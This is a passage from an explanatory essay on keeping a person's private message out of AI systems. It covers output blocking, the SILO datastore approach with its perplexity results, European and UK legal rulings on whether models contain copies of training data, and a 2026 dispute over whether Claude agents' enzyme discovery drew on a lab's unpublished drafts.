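Output blocking stops any reply that contains the sentence, without changing the model. It works immediately, but it misses rewordings, and a broader rule can block too much. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A rule against "Mangwon-dong" would protect Sora but leave the chatbot unable to discuss a whole neighbourhood of Seoul.

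### Keeping risky text outside the model

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by not training their model on text that someone might later want removed. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on low-risk material, mainly public-domain text and permissively licensed code. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a separate datastore that the model uses only when generating text.

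They tested two ways of using the datastore. One retrieves a passage and adds it to the model's input, as in RAG. The other works token by token. The datastore holds each token with a vector representing the text that came before it. As the model writes, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the current context and checks which tokens followed them. The next token's probability is then

λ p_model + (1 − λ) p_datastore

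where λ sets how much weight the model's own prediction gets.

The researchers compared the results with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on risky text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | SILO without datastore | SILO with retrieved passages | SILO with token lookup | Pythia |
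|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Books, mostly copyrighted | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Token lookup closed 91% of the average gap with Pythia, and retrieved passages closed 27%. The gap varied widely by type of text, and SILO beat Pythia on emails but remained far behind on books. This test favored SILO, because each datastore contained the same kind of text as the test. On ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, SILO with token lookup averaged 71.1% and Pythia 70.8%. These were small text-prediction models rather than chatbots.

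If Sora's chat were in the datastore, the operator could remove it entry by entry. Min and colleagues point out that removed text is guaranteed not to affect any prediction. No unlearning method provides this guarantee. The operator also would not need to retrain a ranker, because the same low-risk model computes the vectors.

To meet the guarantee, the operator would also have to delete or recompute the vectors for Sora's boyfriend's reply, because they represent the text before it, including her message. Copies elsewhere in the datastore would remain. Until someone asks for deletion, the datastore makes private text easier to reproduce, as the low score on Enron emails suggests. SILO makes it easier to honour Sora's objection, but she first has to find out that her message is in the datastore.

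### Whether the model contains a copy

If the operator did train a model on Sora's message, her right to have it removed depends partly on whether the model still contains it. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, only numerical relationships between fragments of words. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. On this view, Sora could demand that the chatbot stop repeating her sentence, but not that the operator change the model.

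The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not anonymous in every case, and told regulators to examine each one (EDPB, 2024). According to the analysis *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their data with queries. The opinion doesn't bind companies, but regulators will probably follow it.

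The EDPB's approach is more persuasive. A compressed file has no readable words in it either, yet it still contains a copy. The better test is whether someone could realistically extract the text. However, this test makes the law depend on extraction audits, and a failed extraction is only weak evidence that the text isn't there.

On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that a model which does not store or reproduce the works it was trained on is not an "infringing copy" of them, even if its developers copied them during training. A Munich court reached a contrasting result on 11 November, when it ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies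 inside the model and held that the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover them.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London judge had found that the model before her did not store the photographs. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and the Munich judgment could also be appealed. Copyright would help Sora little in any case, because a sentence about her shifts is probably too short and ordinary to qualify for it.

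The EU's highest court may leave the question open for now. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the court recommends treating the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing indicates that Gemini was trained on the publisher's articles. He still discusses training, including the status of the finished model, but says that some of his views on it are provisional.

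His main advice concerns retrieval. According to Rijo's summary in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights if its answers let readers skip the article or if it gets past a paywall, but facts remain free to use. The opinion does not bind the court, which Digital Policy Alert listed as still deliberating in late November 2026.

### An enzyme and an unpublished thesis

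A dispute in 2026 shows how little outsiders can establish from the output alone. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that agents running on its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viral DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

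Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had published nothing, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models." Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the main statements.

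In October Mestre told CNN that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his. According to a summary of the interview in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show a connection. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic's account implied.

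That is possible. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified one of the enzymes, and another scientist told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. The agents may also have found the pattern independently, because it was in the DNA they were searching.

Mestre can show when he wrote his drafts, but Anthropic holds the other evidence: the training data, the records of who opened which chats, and the agents' full transcripts. An independent auditor could search the training data for distinctive phrases from the drafts, such as "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. Anthropic's denial would be much stronger if the search found nothing, although the data could still contain a reworded version. Finding the drafts would disprove the denial but would not show whether the agents had needed them. Testing that would require Anthropic to train a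 model without the drafts and see whether its agents found the same pattern.
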